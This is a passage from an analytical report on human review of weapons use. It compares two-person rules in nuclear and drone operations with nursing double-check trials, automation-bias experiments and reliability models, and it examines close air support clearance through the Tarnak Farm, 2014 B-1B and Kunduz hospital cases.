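Supporters of a second vote argue that any one person can panic, fall ill or judge badly, and that the only check at present is that officers might refuse an order. Opponents argue that a US president may have only minutes to answer an attack, and that an enemy might hope to block retaliation by killing one of the voters. Wellerstein describes a proposal to require consent from the next two people in the line of succession, but let the president decide alone if they could not be reached in time. Lewis and Tertrais prefer requiring the president to consult others without giving them a veto, and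 they found no evidence that adversaries consider countries less credible when they decide collectively. The objection about speed is much weaker when the United States would be striking first, because it could choose the moment.

### Where conventional weapons need one person or two

Aircraft that carry nuclear weapons differ in how many people must act in the cockpit. The B-2 bomber has separate consent panels for the pilot and the mission commander, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024). Each panel has guarded switches for unlocking and prearming nuclear weapons. For the single-seat F-35A fighter, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S./NATO Dual Capable Aircraft* (2022) lists one nuclear consent switch.

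The fighter therefore depends more on controls outside the cockpit. Two people must check the seals on its weapon switches before and after any work there. The 2013 instruction also barred anyone with only interim reliability certification from flying a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, and its 2020 replacement keeps that ban.

One person can often release a conventional weapon. The pilot of a single-seat fighter, for example, can arm and drop a bomb alone, even when the rules require spoken clearance first.

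Larger armed drones often have two people at the controls. On the US MQ-9 Reaper, the pilot flies the aircraft and fires, while a sensor operator points the camera and keeps a laser on the target. Both must act for a laser-guided missile to hit the chosen target. A sensor operator who disagrees can withhold the laser, or move it to open ground while the missile is in flight.

Dividing a drone strike between a pilot and a sensor operator is a weaker safeguard than a two-key switch. The pilot can fire whether or not the sensor operator agrees, and a satellite-guided bomb does not need the sensor operator's laser. The pilot is usually an officer and the sensor operator usually an enlisted airman, so objecting may mean challenging a superior. Both watch the same video, so an image that misleads one can easily mislead the other. In the small drone teams common in Ukraine, a commander decides whether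 to engage, but the pilot may be physically able to attack without that decision.

The nuclear rules only partly suit conventional weapons. A missile crew may never have to launch, and a single unauthorised launch would be a catastrophe, so the Air Force can justify long delays and extra staff to prevent one. Drone crews fire far more often, and the best-known bad strikes resulted from mistaken beliefs rather than rogue operators. A physical two-person lock is most useful where one operator could do exceptional harm alone, for example by releasing many weapons with one command. For an ordinary strike, it matters more that the second person can examine the evidence.

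### Choices for a designer

Putting both people in the same room lets them watch each other and talk, which helps if the second person's job is to catch mistakes. It also lets an attacker threaten both at once, as the Brink's-Mat robbers did. Separating them makes this harder but not impossible. In 2004, robbers took control of the separate homes of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast, threatened their families and forced the officials to help empty the vault.

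People who work apart also need a reliable link, and the remote person can judge only what the link transmits. A camera is a cheaper substitute for a second person in the room. Pedersen cites a 2009 US defence panel on biological laboratories, which found that video monitoring could detect and deter wrongdoing better than a two-person rule, and called the rule costly and bad for morale. But someone watching a camera can only raise the alarm, unless the system also requires that person's consent.

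Rank matters less when a mechanism requires both people to act, because a junior officer can stop a launch by not turning a key. If only a rule requires agreement, the junior officer may have to object aloud while the senior one goes ahead. Experience also matters. If both people are new, both may miss a wrong step. The Air Force does not let two people with interim certification form a team.

Requiring two people to act simultaneously is better proof that both are present than letting them act in sequence. Software that accepts two approvals in sequence may let one person enter both, using a colleague's password. Separate consoles with physical tokens and a short time limit would make this much harder. Acting in sequence does let the second person inspect what the first selected before anything happens, though the second person may treat the first approval as evidence that the target is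 sound. A designer can combine the two methods by giving the second person time to review the target and then requiring both people to press together. If the target changes in between, the system should cancel both approvals.

The designer must also decide what happens when the second person is missing. Under U.S. Air Force rules, if only one launch centre can still monitor and cancel launches, its crew must normally remove its launch codes and keep only the code that cancels a launch. At advanced readiness the crew may keep the launch codes for the time being, but a second crew should join it as soon as the situation permits. Both crews, four officers in all, must then authenticate any order.

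If one of the two people becomes unavailable before a planned conventional strike, the weapon should stay locked until a qualified substitute arrives. The crew may lose the target while waiting, but letting one person continue would give an operator who wanted to act alone a reason to make the second person unavailable. A crew defending itself against an incoming missile may have no time to find a substitute, so the specification can allow one person to fire. It should limit this exception to defensive weapons, require a record of each use, and prevent the remaining operator from switching it on for an ordinary strike.

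## Making the second check independent

A lock that needs two people can stop one of them from firing without orders, but both may still agree on the wrong target. The second person can catch that mistake only if they are free to reach a different answer. A check is independent if the second reviewer doesn't know what the first one concluded, and primed if they do. For example, an analyst primes the check by asking a colleague "launcher by the north bridge, can you confirm?" before the colleague looks at the image.

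The best evidence on both kinds of check comes from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them.

### Double checks in a children's hospital

In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how the nurses prepared and checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked the dose then compared the observers' notes with the patient's chart to find errors. Hospital policy required an independent check for most drugs. The policy included a flow chart of the steps and an instruction not to share details of the drug beforehand.

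| | Check mandatory | Check optional |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| No check or an incomplete one | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds of an error with a check, relative to without | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

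The error rates are high because the researchers counted departures from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions and hospital policy, but not timing errors. The last row adjusts for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, and the brackets show the range of plausible values.

Where checks were mandatory, they made no clear difference. The true effect could be anything from a 35 percent cut in the odds of an error to a 21 percent increase. This result is almost no evidence about independent checks, because nurses performed only 36 of them on these doses. Nearly all the checks were primed, even though a detailed policy required independence.

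Optional checks were associated with fewer errors, although nearly all of them were primed too. A nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd may get a colleague's full attention on the doubtful point. But the nurses who asked may also have been working in calmer conditions; for example, they were less likely to be doing two things at once. The researchers adjusted for that but could not adjust for how careful each nurse was. However, nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, and one might expect them to make more errors. The study can't separate these explanations.

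Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours a day.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks. It also warns that a completed record doesn't prove anyone made an independent check. Similarly, two signatures on a strike approval don't prove that the second signer checked independently.

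### Trials with planted errors

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Only three of the studies distinguished independent checks from primed ones. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* objected that all seven studies that tested for a link with errors found fewer errors with a double check. The 2020 review counted three of those seven as showing no effect. PSQH may have counted differences small enough to be due to chance.

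Planted errors give a clearer test because the researchers know what the nurses should have found. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated patient. The scenario contained a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, every double-checking pair caught the wrong vial, compared with 54 percent of the single-checking pairs.

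Catching the two errors required different kinds of work. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. A nurse can catch a wrong vial that way. To catch a wrong dose in the prescription, which two thirds of the double-checking pairs missed, the nurse has to question the prescription itself. Pfeiffer regards that as critical thinking rather than checking. For weapons, comparing a typed target number with the written order is like checking the vial, while deciding whether the truck really is a launcher is similar to questioning the prescription.

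The second person can catch more errors when told exactly what to compare. In a simulation that ECRI describes, nurses using a checklist for a second check detected 15 percent of wrong-patient errors. When the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers, they detected 80 percent.

These studies leave open whether two nurses checking independently catch more errors than one. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. Researchers paired 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each of the 41 pairs worked through simulated drug rounds with planted errors, using single checks for some and independent double checks for others, in random order.

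| Share of planted errors detected | One nurse | Two nurses checking independently |
|---|---:|---:|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Nurses with less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Independent checking helped overall, but all of the gain came from experienced nurses. Newer nurses appeared to do worse, though the difference was small enough to be chance. They did detect 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this tendency to put in less effort when others share the task social loafing. Independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

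The trial had no primed checks for comparison, so it can't show whether the gain came from hiding the first answer or simply from having a second nurse. Newer nurses did better alone than experienced ones, which is surprising and may be partly luck, so the split by experience also needs some caution. All the nurses met far more errors than they would on a ward, with 640 chances to catch one in 1,160 doses. An operator who rarely sees a bad target may be less alert than these nurses were.

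### Two people watching one machine

Unlike a drug label, targeting software makes recommendations. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes experiments on whether a second person helps when a machine gives bad advice.

In the first experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to gauges and map markers. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

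Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. Yet the aid improved their overall score, because it was right most of the time.

The second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor and did multiplication problems, to imitate a copilot's other duties. Across both groups, participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a second person made no significant difference. If the two people in a pair had missed errors independently at that rate, and either could have stopped a wrong response, pairs would have followed fewer than two on average.

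Both members of a pair could see the accurate gauges, so they had the information they needed to overrule the aid. Adding the word "verify" to each instruction did not help either, perhaps because, unlike the hospital checklist, it didn't name the facts to compare. Teaching students about automation bias before they started did help. Those students followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), a journal article on crews and solo operators, reports the same pattern.

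The participants were students, and the simulation was simple. Skitka says a related simulator study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) directly recorded how hard each person was looking, which Skitka's experiment didn't measure. In the study, 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses by clicking to reveal the underlying readings. Half believed they alone were responsible for the checks. The others believed they shared the job with the person at the next workstation and that only the team's result would count.

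People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses. People who thought they had a partner checked 85, and they checked slightly less as the session went on. Pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit. If partners had each checked as many diagnoses as people working alone, and had chosen them independently, pairs would have covered about 137.

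This loss can be avoided. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments with a similar task, this time with automation that sometimes failed. People who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and as a pair they did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

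People can also rely on a machine as their partner. Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) describes an experiment in which some people inspected circuit boards alone and others inspected them after a robot had. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working after it found an average of 3.3, while people working alone found 4.2, so those with the robot missed about twice as many. An operator who receives targets that software has already screened is in much the same position.

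### Calculating what a second reviewer adds

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants can estimate how much protection a second person adds by using the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which grades how strongly one failure makes another more likely. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out THERP's five formulas. Each takes *k*, the chance that the second action fails when nothing links it to the first, and gives the chance that that action fails once the first has failed.

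Suppose each of two reviewers, working alone, misses 10 percent of bad targets (*k* = 0.10). The chance that both miss the same bad target is 10 percent times the result of the formula.

| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss a bad target |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | *k* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
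| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Out of 1,000 bad targets, the first reviewer lets 100 through. A fully independent second reviewer stops 90 of those. With high dependence the second reviewer stops only 45, and with complete dependence the second reviewer stops none.

The formulas are more precise than the evidence behind them. Yang and Park point out that the three middle levels, which amount to 5, 14.3 and 50 percent of the way from independence to certain failure, have no documented basis. Their own preliminary estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from about 20 to 100 percent. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures, in successive actions by one person rather than by two reviewers. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a newer method that starts by identifying what connects the two failures. Designers can use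 the table to compare two arrangements, but not to predict how many bad strikes either will let through.

The 2026 nursing trial offers a rough test. Single nurses missed 33.7 percent of the planted errors. If two nurses had missed errors independently, pairs would have missed 11.4 percent. The pairs were supposed to check separately, but they missed 22.3 percent, almost exactly the 22.5 percent that THERP gives for high dependence. Social loafing probably explains part of the gap.

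Reviewers who never speak to each other also tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all bad targets are obvious and never missed, and each reviewer independently misses 20 percent of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10 percent overall, and both miss 2 percent, rather than the 1 percent expected if their misses were unrelated.

Shared data can do much more damage. Suppose that 5 of every 100 bad targets come from an outdated file, that both reviewers rely on that file and that nothing in it looks wrong. Both will approve all five. If each independently misses 10 percent of the other 95, about one more will get through, making six in total. More careful reviewing could stop only that last one. Similarly, if a recognition program labels a tanker as a launcher and both reviewers have only that label to go on, their agreement adds no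 evidence.

A supervisor may be an even weaker check than a colleague. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, considered a supervisor who tells an operator to reopen a valve. They estimated, from judgement rather than measurement, that if the operator forgets, there is a 90 percent chance the supervisor will wrongly believe the job is done, because staff nearly always carry out such instructions. They advised analysts not to count on the supervisor to catch the error. A commander who receives hundreds of sound nominations from the same staff has a similar reason to assume the next one is sound.

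### When more reviewers make things worse

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at US nuclear sites, as many experts wanted after the September 11 attacks, could make the sites less secure. A military may be similarly tempted to add a third and a fourth reviewer if two let a bad target through.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. An added part can cause a fault that disables the whole system, as when a new guard turns out to be working for the attackers. People may shirk because others share the job. They may also take more risks because they feel protected. In targeting, an analyst might nominate a doubtful building, assuming the lawyer or commander will reject it if it is wrong.

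Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure. This is only a guess, since the reviewers may instead have all worked from drawings with the same fault.

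Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much Sagan's case on shirking depends on the assumed loss of effectiveness from each added guard. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard lowers it by 15 percent of its current value. The table applies both rules to reviewers who each have a chance to catch a bad target.

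| Reviewers | Chance that at least one catches it, Sagan's rule | Chance that at least one catches it, Bunn's rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn finds the second rule more plausible because the guards at many sites with large guard forces are clearly not useless. Neither rule is based on data, but under both, a second reviewer helps and reviewers after the third add little or nothing. Both rules also assume that, apart from shirking, reviewers fail independently. If reviewers share data, the later signatures would be worth even less.

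*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer to simulate Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, common faults could make adding guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the effect of common faults, but overconfidence alone did not make the system backfire. For a targeting team, this suggests dealing with shared sources of error before adding people. Bunn advised measuring performance in realistic exercises run by people outside the guard force.

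### Designing the second review

The second reviewer should start from different evidence. If the first reviewer identified the truck from drone video, the second could use a recent satellite image or a report from someone who has seen the vehicle. Two documents do not count as two sources if one copies the other, so the screen should show where each piece of information came from. A second recognition program may not help much if its developers trained it on the same images. The bill in Congress would require a second source not produced exclusively by AI, but a force could satisfy it with an old database entry that the AI had also used.

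If there is only one image, the second reviewer can still identify the object with the software's label hidden, and see the file only after answering. The reviewer needs the file to decide whether the target is lawful, so the design should make identifying the object and approving the attack separate steps.

A written rule is unlikely to keep the first answer hidden, as the Sydney hospital's policy shows. Software can hide each reviewer's answer until both have committed to theirs. Reviewers who sit together may still overhear each other, so they need separate rooms or an enforced rule of silence. Reading coordinates back over the radio has a different purpose. It tests whether a message arrived correctly, so both people need to hear the same words.

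If the two answers differ, the weapon should stay locked while someone obtains new evidence. Asking the reviewers to talk until they agree would lose much of the benefit of independent checks. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people often gave up correct answers when a robot disagreed with them, and a senior officer may be more persuasive than a robot. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some second nurses falsely reassured a first nurse who was right to be worried. PSQH describes cases in which the more experienced nurse gave the reassurance.

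Each reviewer should have the authority to stop the strike alone, without first convincing a superior. It helps if the junior reviewer answers first or if neither can see the other's rank. Letting either reviewer stop the strike also means that more valid strikes are stopped. If each reviewer independently rejects 5 percent of valid targets by mistake, the pair will stop strikes on almost 10 percent of them.

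The record should name each reviewer and keep the answer each gave before seeing the other's. Recording only that "the team" approved a target would recreate the conditions in which people checked least. In the 2018 experiments, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore their effort. Commanders should give that feedback on both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, because reviewers who hear only about missed targets will learn to approve more. Teaching reviewers about automation bias costs little, though Skitka's results suggest it won't help them notice something the software has failed to flag.

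Two experienced reviewers are the best pair where a force has enough of them. The nursing trial gives little reason to expect much from two newcomers, and pairing a newcomer with a veteran encourages the newcomer to defer unless the system hides their answers from each other.

A force may not have enough second reviewers for every target. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as at the Sydney hospital, second reviewers would have needed about 1,400 hours to check the roughly 13,000 targets of the US campaign against Iran, or 36 hours a day. A force that can hit that many targets can staff those hours, although a proper review of a building would often take longer than checking a syringe. For a truck that may drive away in two minutes, the force may have to rely on one well-trained reviewer. It should then record the approval as one person's judgement, even if a colleague glanced at the same screen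 and agreed.

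## Clearing an air strike through a controller on the ground

Air strikes near friendly troops already depend on a spoken check between the pilot and a soldier on the ground. The pilot can see a wide area but often can't tell one group of armed men from another. The soldier knows where the friendly troops are but can't see where the pilot is aiming. By comparing what they know, they can catch errors that neither would notice alone.

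The person on the ground is usually a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), whom the military has certified to direct close air support, meaning air attacks close to friendly troops. NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), the alliance's standard for these controllers, uses this title instead of the older "forward air controller". The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets minimum standards for training and certifying JTACs.

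### From approval to release

The main US procedure is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3*. The public cannot read the current edition. Their *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, lists it among publications that require a military access card. The steps below follow the November 2014 edition, which is public.

The ground commander approves the target and accepts the risk to nearby troops. The controller then tells the crew where the enemy and friendly forces are and how to carry out the attack, for example by finding the target with its own sensors or by bombing a set of coordinates.

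Next, the controller reads the crew a nine-line attack brief. The lines always come in the same order, so the crew can tell when something is missing. For the truck beside the low building, the brief might contain the following details.

| Line | Content | Invented example |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Where the attack run starts | A point named "Ford" |
| 2 | Heading from there to the target | 045 degrees |
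| 3 | Distance to the target | 8 nautical miles |
| 4 | Height of the target above sea level | 1,450 feet |
| 5 | Description | Truck with rocket launcher, beside a low building |
| 6 | Location | Map grid |
| 7 | How the controller will mark the target | Smoke |
| 8 | Nearest friendly troops | 600 metres south |
| 9 | How to leave | Turn left, back to "Ford" |

The controller adds any restrictions, such as a direction of attack that keeps an overshooting bomb away from friendly troops. The crew must read back the target's elevation, its location and the restrictions. The readback catches mistakes in speaking, hearing and typing. If a crew enters 4127 as 4217 in a grid that counts in tens of metres, the aim point moves 900 metres. A crew bombing coordinates should read them from the aircraft or the weapon rather than from its notes, so that the readback also checks the coordinates entered.

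A readback can't show that the coordinates were right, so the controller and crew also confirm that they are looking at the same target, a step called correlation. The controller usually starts with something large, such as a river, and works down to a bridge and then the target truck. The crew says "tally" when it sees the target and "visual" when it sees the friendly position. Correlation is a much better test if the crew also describes something the controller hasn't mentioned, such as a second vehicle, because a crew that only answers "yes" to "do you see the truck?" has been primed to expect one.

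The crew reports when the aircraft begins its attack run, then waits for clearance. The controller can stop the attack by calling "abort" three times. The 2014 edition added guidance on aborting after launch, which is possible only with weapons that someone can still steer.

### The three types of control

The controller's clearance depends on the type of control, which the controller chooses before the attack.

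| Type | What the controller must see | What one clearance covers | Words of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both the aircraft and the target, on every attack | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
| 2 | Possibly neither; the controller can rely on another observer or on video | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
| 3 | Neither, but the controller must follow the radio and be able to abort | Several attacks within one engagement, under stated restrictions | "Cleared to engage" |

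"Cleared hot" lets the crew release weapons on that run only, and each further run needs a new clearance. "Cleared to engage" lets the crew attack repeatedly and choose when, within the limits the controller set, which makes it a small form of batch approval.

Type 1 control gives the controller the most direct evidence, but the controller may have to stand where the enemy can see them. It also works very poorly for a bomber flying several kilometres up at night. Under Type 2, each attack still needs a separate decision, but the person deciding may not have seen the target. A specification that requires "positive clearance for each attack" would permit this, so it should also state who must see the target.

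### Who can say no

The ground commander, the controller and the aircrew can each, in effect, veto an attack. The commander decides whether to ask for it. The controller speaks for the commander on the radio and gives or withholds clearance. Only the crew physically controls the weapon, and it can refuse to release it, even after hearing "cleared hot", if it can't identify the target or believes the attack would be unlawful.

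A crew may assume the controller can see the building, while the controller assumes the crew would object if the building looked wrong. Three investigated failures show how such assumptions, or an exception to the rules, can keep the check from working.

### Tarnak Farm, 2002

On 17 April 2002, two American F-16s flew past Tarnak Farm, a training range near Kandahar, Afghanistan, where Canadian soldiers were practising at night with live ammunition. One of the pilots, Major Harry Schmidt, saw the firing, took it for an attack on aircraft and asked permission to use his jet's cannon. A controller aboard a radar plane told him to stand by, then to hold fire and send more details.

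Schmidt reported men on a road and what looked like artillery firing at the jets, and said he was attacking in self-defence. The controller acknowledged the message without repeating the order to hold fire. Schmidt dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight. The warning that friendly troops were there came just after the bomb hit.

No JTAC was involved, and Schmidt and the controller never agreed on a target. Schmidt believed the jets were under fire, while the controller was still trying to find out who was shooting. The coalition investigation board blamed the flight leader's poor leadership and Schmidt's lack of flight discipline, and found that the attack broke the rules of engagement.

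The spoken check was working until Schmidt invoked self-defence, which doesn't require clearance. Forces need some such exception, because a crew under attack may die waiting for an answer. But it also lets a crew that wrongly believes it is under attack skip the one step that might correct the mistake. A narrower exception could require a crew to fly out of range first if it can do so safely, since aircraft can escape much more easily than soldiers on the ground.

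### The B-1B strike, June 2014

On 9 June 2014, an American B-1B bomber killed five US soldiers and one Afghan soldier near Arghandab in southern Afghanistan. A qualified controller and the crew had exchanged information over many minutes. U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) reconstructs their exchange, although most names are redacted in the released version.

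At 7:22 p.m., the controller gave the bomber's crew the positions of three friendly groups waiting for helicopters. One group came under fire at 7:49. Two minutes later, the crew saw muzzle flashes at that group's reported position, and the controller confirmed that the flashes came from friendly troops.

The group then split up, and six men climbed a nearby ridge to shoot back. Someone whose name is withheld in the report learned that a team had moved uphill, but the people involved did not pass this on effectively. At 7:54, the crew reported new muzzle flashes close to the friendly position and, after correcting itself, placed them 150 metres away.

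The controller asked whether the crew could see any infrared strobes, the flashing lights that US troops wore so that aircraft could recognise them. The crew answered "negative IR strobes", and the controller told them to stand by for the nine-line brief. The bomber's targeting pod could not detect those strobes, but U.S. Central Command found that both the crew and the team on the ground thought it could.

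The question was sensible, but the crew would have given the same answer whoever was on the ridge, because the pod could not detect strobes. Suppose the controller had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the flashes came from friendly troops. If the pod had been able to detect strobes nine times out of ten, a report of no strobes would have cut that chance to about 1 percent. With this pod, the report should have left the chance at 10 percent.

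According to The Washington Times (2014), one of the pilots also looked for strobes through night-vision goggles and saw none. The newspaper reported separately that the bomber's five-mile orbit put it beyond the goggles' range. This check, like the earlier one, therefore could not establish that there were no strobes.

At 8:01, the controller read out a nine-line brief that put the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target. The troops had earlier reported a position about 150 metres southeast of it. A readback would not have corrected the error, because the crew would have repeated it. The ground commander, who believed the group was under effective fire, approved the target.

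The bomber then needed about 21 minutes and four passes to drop its two bombs. That was ample time to count the men in the group and ask where each one was, but both parties thought they had already settled the question.

Poor preparation also contributed. The controller had joined the team only two or three days earlier and had never worked with it before. The team did not hold a full rehearsal. The pocket maps lacked at least one key location because it fell between two pages. The controller, the ground commander and the sergeant who tracked friendly positions were together more than a kilometre from another group, apparently the one under attack, so none of them was well placed to see who was on the ridge.

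There is some dispute over how much the equipment mattered. The investigating general, Jeffrey Harrigian, concluded that key people "collectively failed to effectively execute the fundamentals", according to Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident*. *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) describes a later television report on whether the pod was the real cause, and quotes a reply that the limitation was not unique to the B-1. Both views can be right, since the pod's blind spot was dangerous mainly because nobody in the conversation knew about it, and they could have learned of it from a line on the crew's checklist.

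### The Kunduz hospital, October 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing at least 42 people. The intended target was a building about 400 metres away, which the Taliban were thought to be using as a command centre.

The controller on the ground could not see either building. According to the US Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, the US team had to rely on a description from the Afghan force that had asked for the strike. Doctors Without Borders, the American branch of MSF, reports that MSF later wanted to know exactly what that description was and who, if anyone, had "eyes on the target".

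The controller sent the correct coordinates, but the gunship had moved off its planned orbit, which made its sensors less accurate. They pointed at an open field about 300 metres from the target. The crew then looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital, AIN (2015) reported.

The aircraft later returned to its proper orbit. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that the coordinates then matched the correct building, but the crew still relied on the description. That description happened to fit the hospital too. U.S. Central Command's *Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike. CENTCOM Summary Memo* describes how, after contact with the ground commander and the controller, the crew turned its weapons back to the building it had seen first.

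The crew, uneasy about the target, circled for more than an hour and repeatedly asked the ground team for confirmation, according to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016). They had good reason to ask. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the airmen saw no hostile fire from the building. They also saw no hospital markings in the dark, although staff had laid a flag flat on the roof.

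The controller knew what the target was supposed to be but couldn't see the building the crew was looking at, so asking again could not tell the crew what that building was. Each answer from the ground accurately described the intended target, and the crew took it as confirmation that the building in view, which was the hospital, was that target. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports the investigation's finding that both the ground commander and the crew wrongly believed the gunship was firing at the intended building.

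The crew could have avoided this circular check by reading out the coordinates of the building in its sights instead of the coordinates it had received. The controller could then have compared the two sets and found a gap of about 400 metres. The comparison would have taken seconds, and the controller wouldn't have needed to see anything.

The investigation also found that the ground commander "lacked the authority to direct the aircrew to engage the facility", according to AIN. A crew can't easily check a commander's authority over the radio, which is one reason for a headquarters to follow the conversation. Campbell said the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters a minute before firing, but nobody there matched them to the list of protected sites in time.

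Calling off the attack also took too long. Red River Radio (2016) quotes the military's account that firing began at about 2:08 a.m., that MSF staff first reached US officials at about 2:19 and that the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38. By that account, nearly two thirds of the attack came after the first call. MSF says the attack lasted more than an hour. The people best able to recognise the error were inside the hospital, and their warning had to pass through several levels of command to reach someone who could abort the strike.

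U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) recommended clearer procedures for the list of protected sites and backup communications in case a system fails. It also recommended a review after every strike on a building, including strikes in self-defence. The report omits some of the investigator's original recommendations because Campbell rejected those he considered unrelated to the direct cause.

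### How often the procedure catches errors

Investigators study attacks that went wrong, so these three cases can't show how often a controller or crew stops a bad one. The US military does not appear to publish figures on that, or on the number of aborted attacks and the reasons for them. Its published air campaign statistics have counted flights and weapons released, but a flight may end without a release because someone caught an error or because nobody needed a bomb.

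There are good reasons to think the procedure helps. Readback checks for a known kind of slip, and a controller who can see both the aircraft and the target has information that the crew lacks. But these reasons come from the procedure's design rather than from measurement, so it could be preventing many or very few wrong strikes for each one it lets through.

A force could collect the missing numbers with little extra work. NATO's standard already includes a sample log for close air support, and a few more entries could record each abort, who called it, what they had noticed and whether a later review showed that they were right. The reviews of strikes on buildings that followed Kunduz would supply the errors that nobody caught. Forces should also log attacks that crews delayed or refused over a mistaken doubt, because such delays and refusals can lead to soldiers' deaths.

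### What digital messages change

Controllers can also send the attack brief as data, which appears on a screen in the cockpit, and the 2014 edition of the US procedure added guidance on doing so. A digital brief removes most of the steps at which someone could mishear or mistype a number, and the crew can load the coordinates directly. It also saves time and works better than speech on a crowded radio channel.

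However, if the sender has the wrong location, a digital message will pass on the error. In the B-1B strike, the controller misstated where the friendly troops were. A digital brief would have put the same wrong position on the crew's map, where it might have looked more convincing than it sounded when spoken.

Digital messages may also lead people to ask each other fewer questions. Writing down a location and reading it aloud gives a crew time to notice that it doesn't fit the map. In the cockpit research that Olson cites, automatic loading made pilots less likely to catch an impossible instruction. No public study seems to have tested whether the same happens with attack briefs, but the tasks are similar enough to make it a concern.

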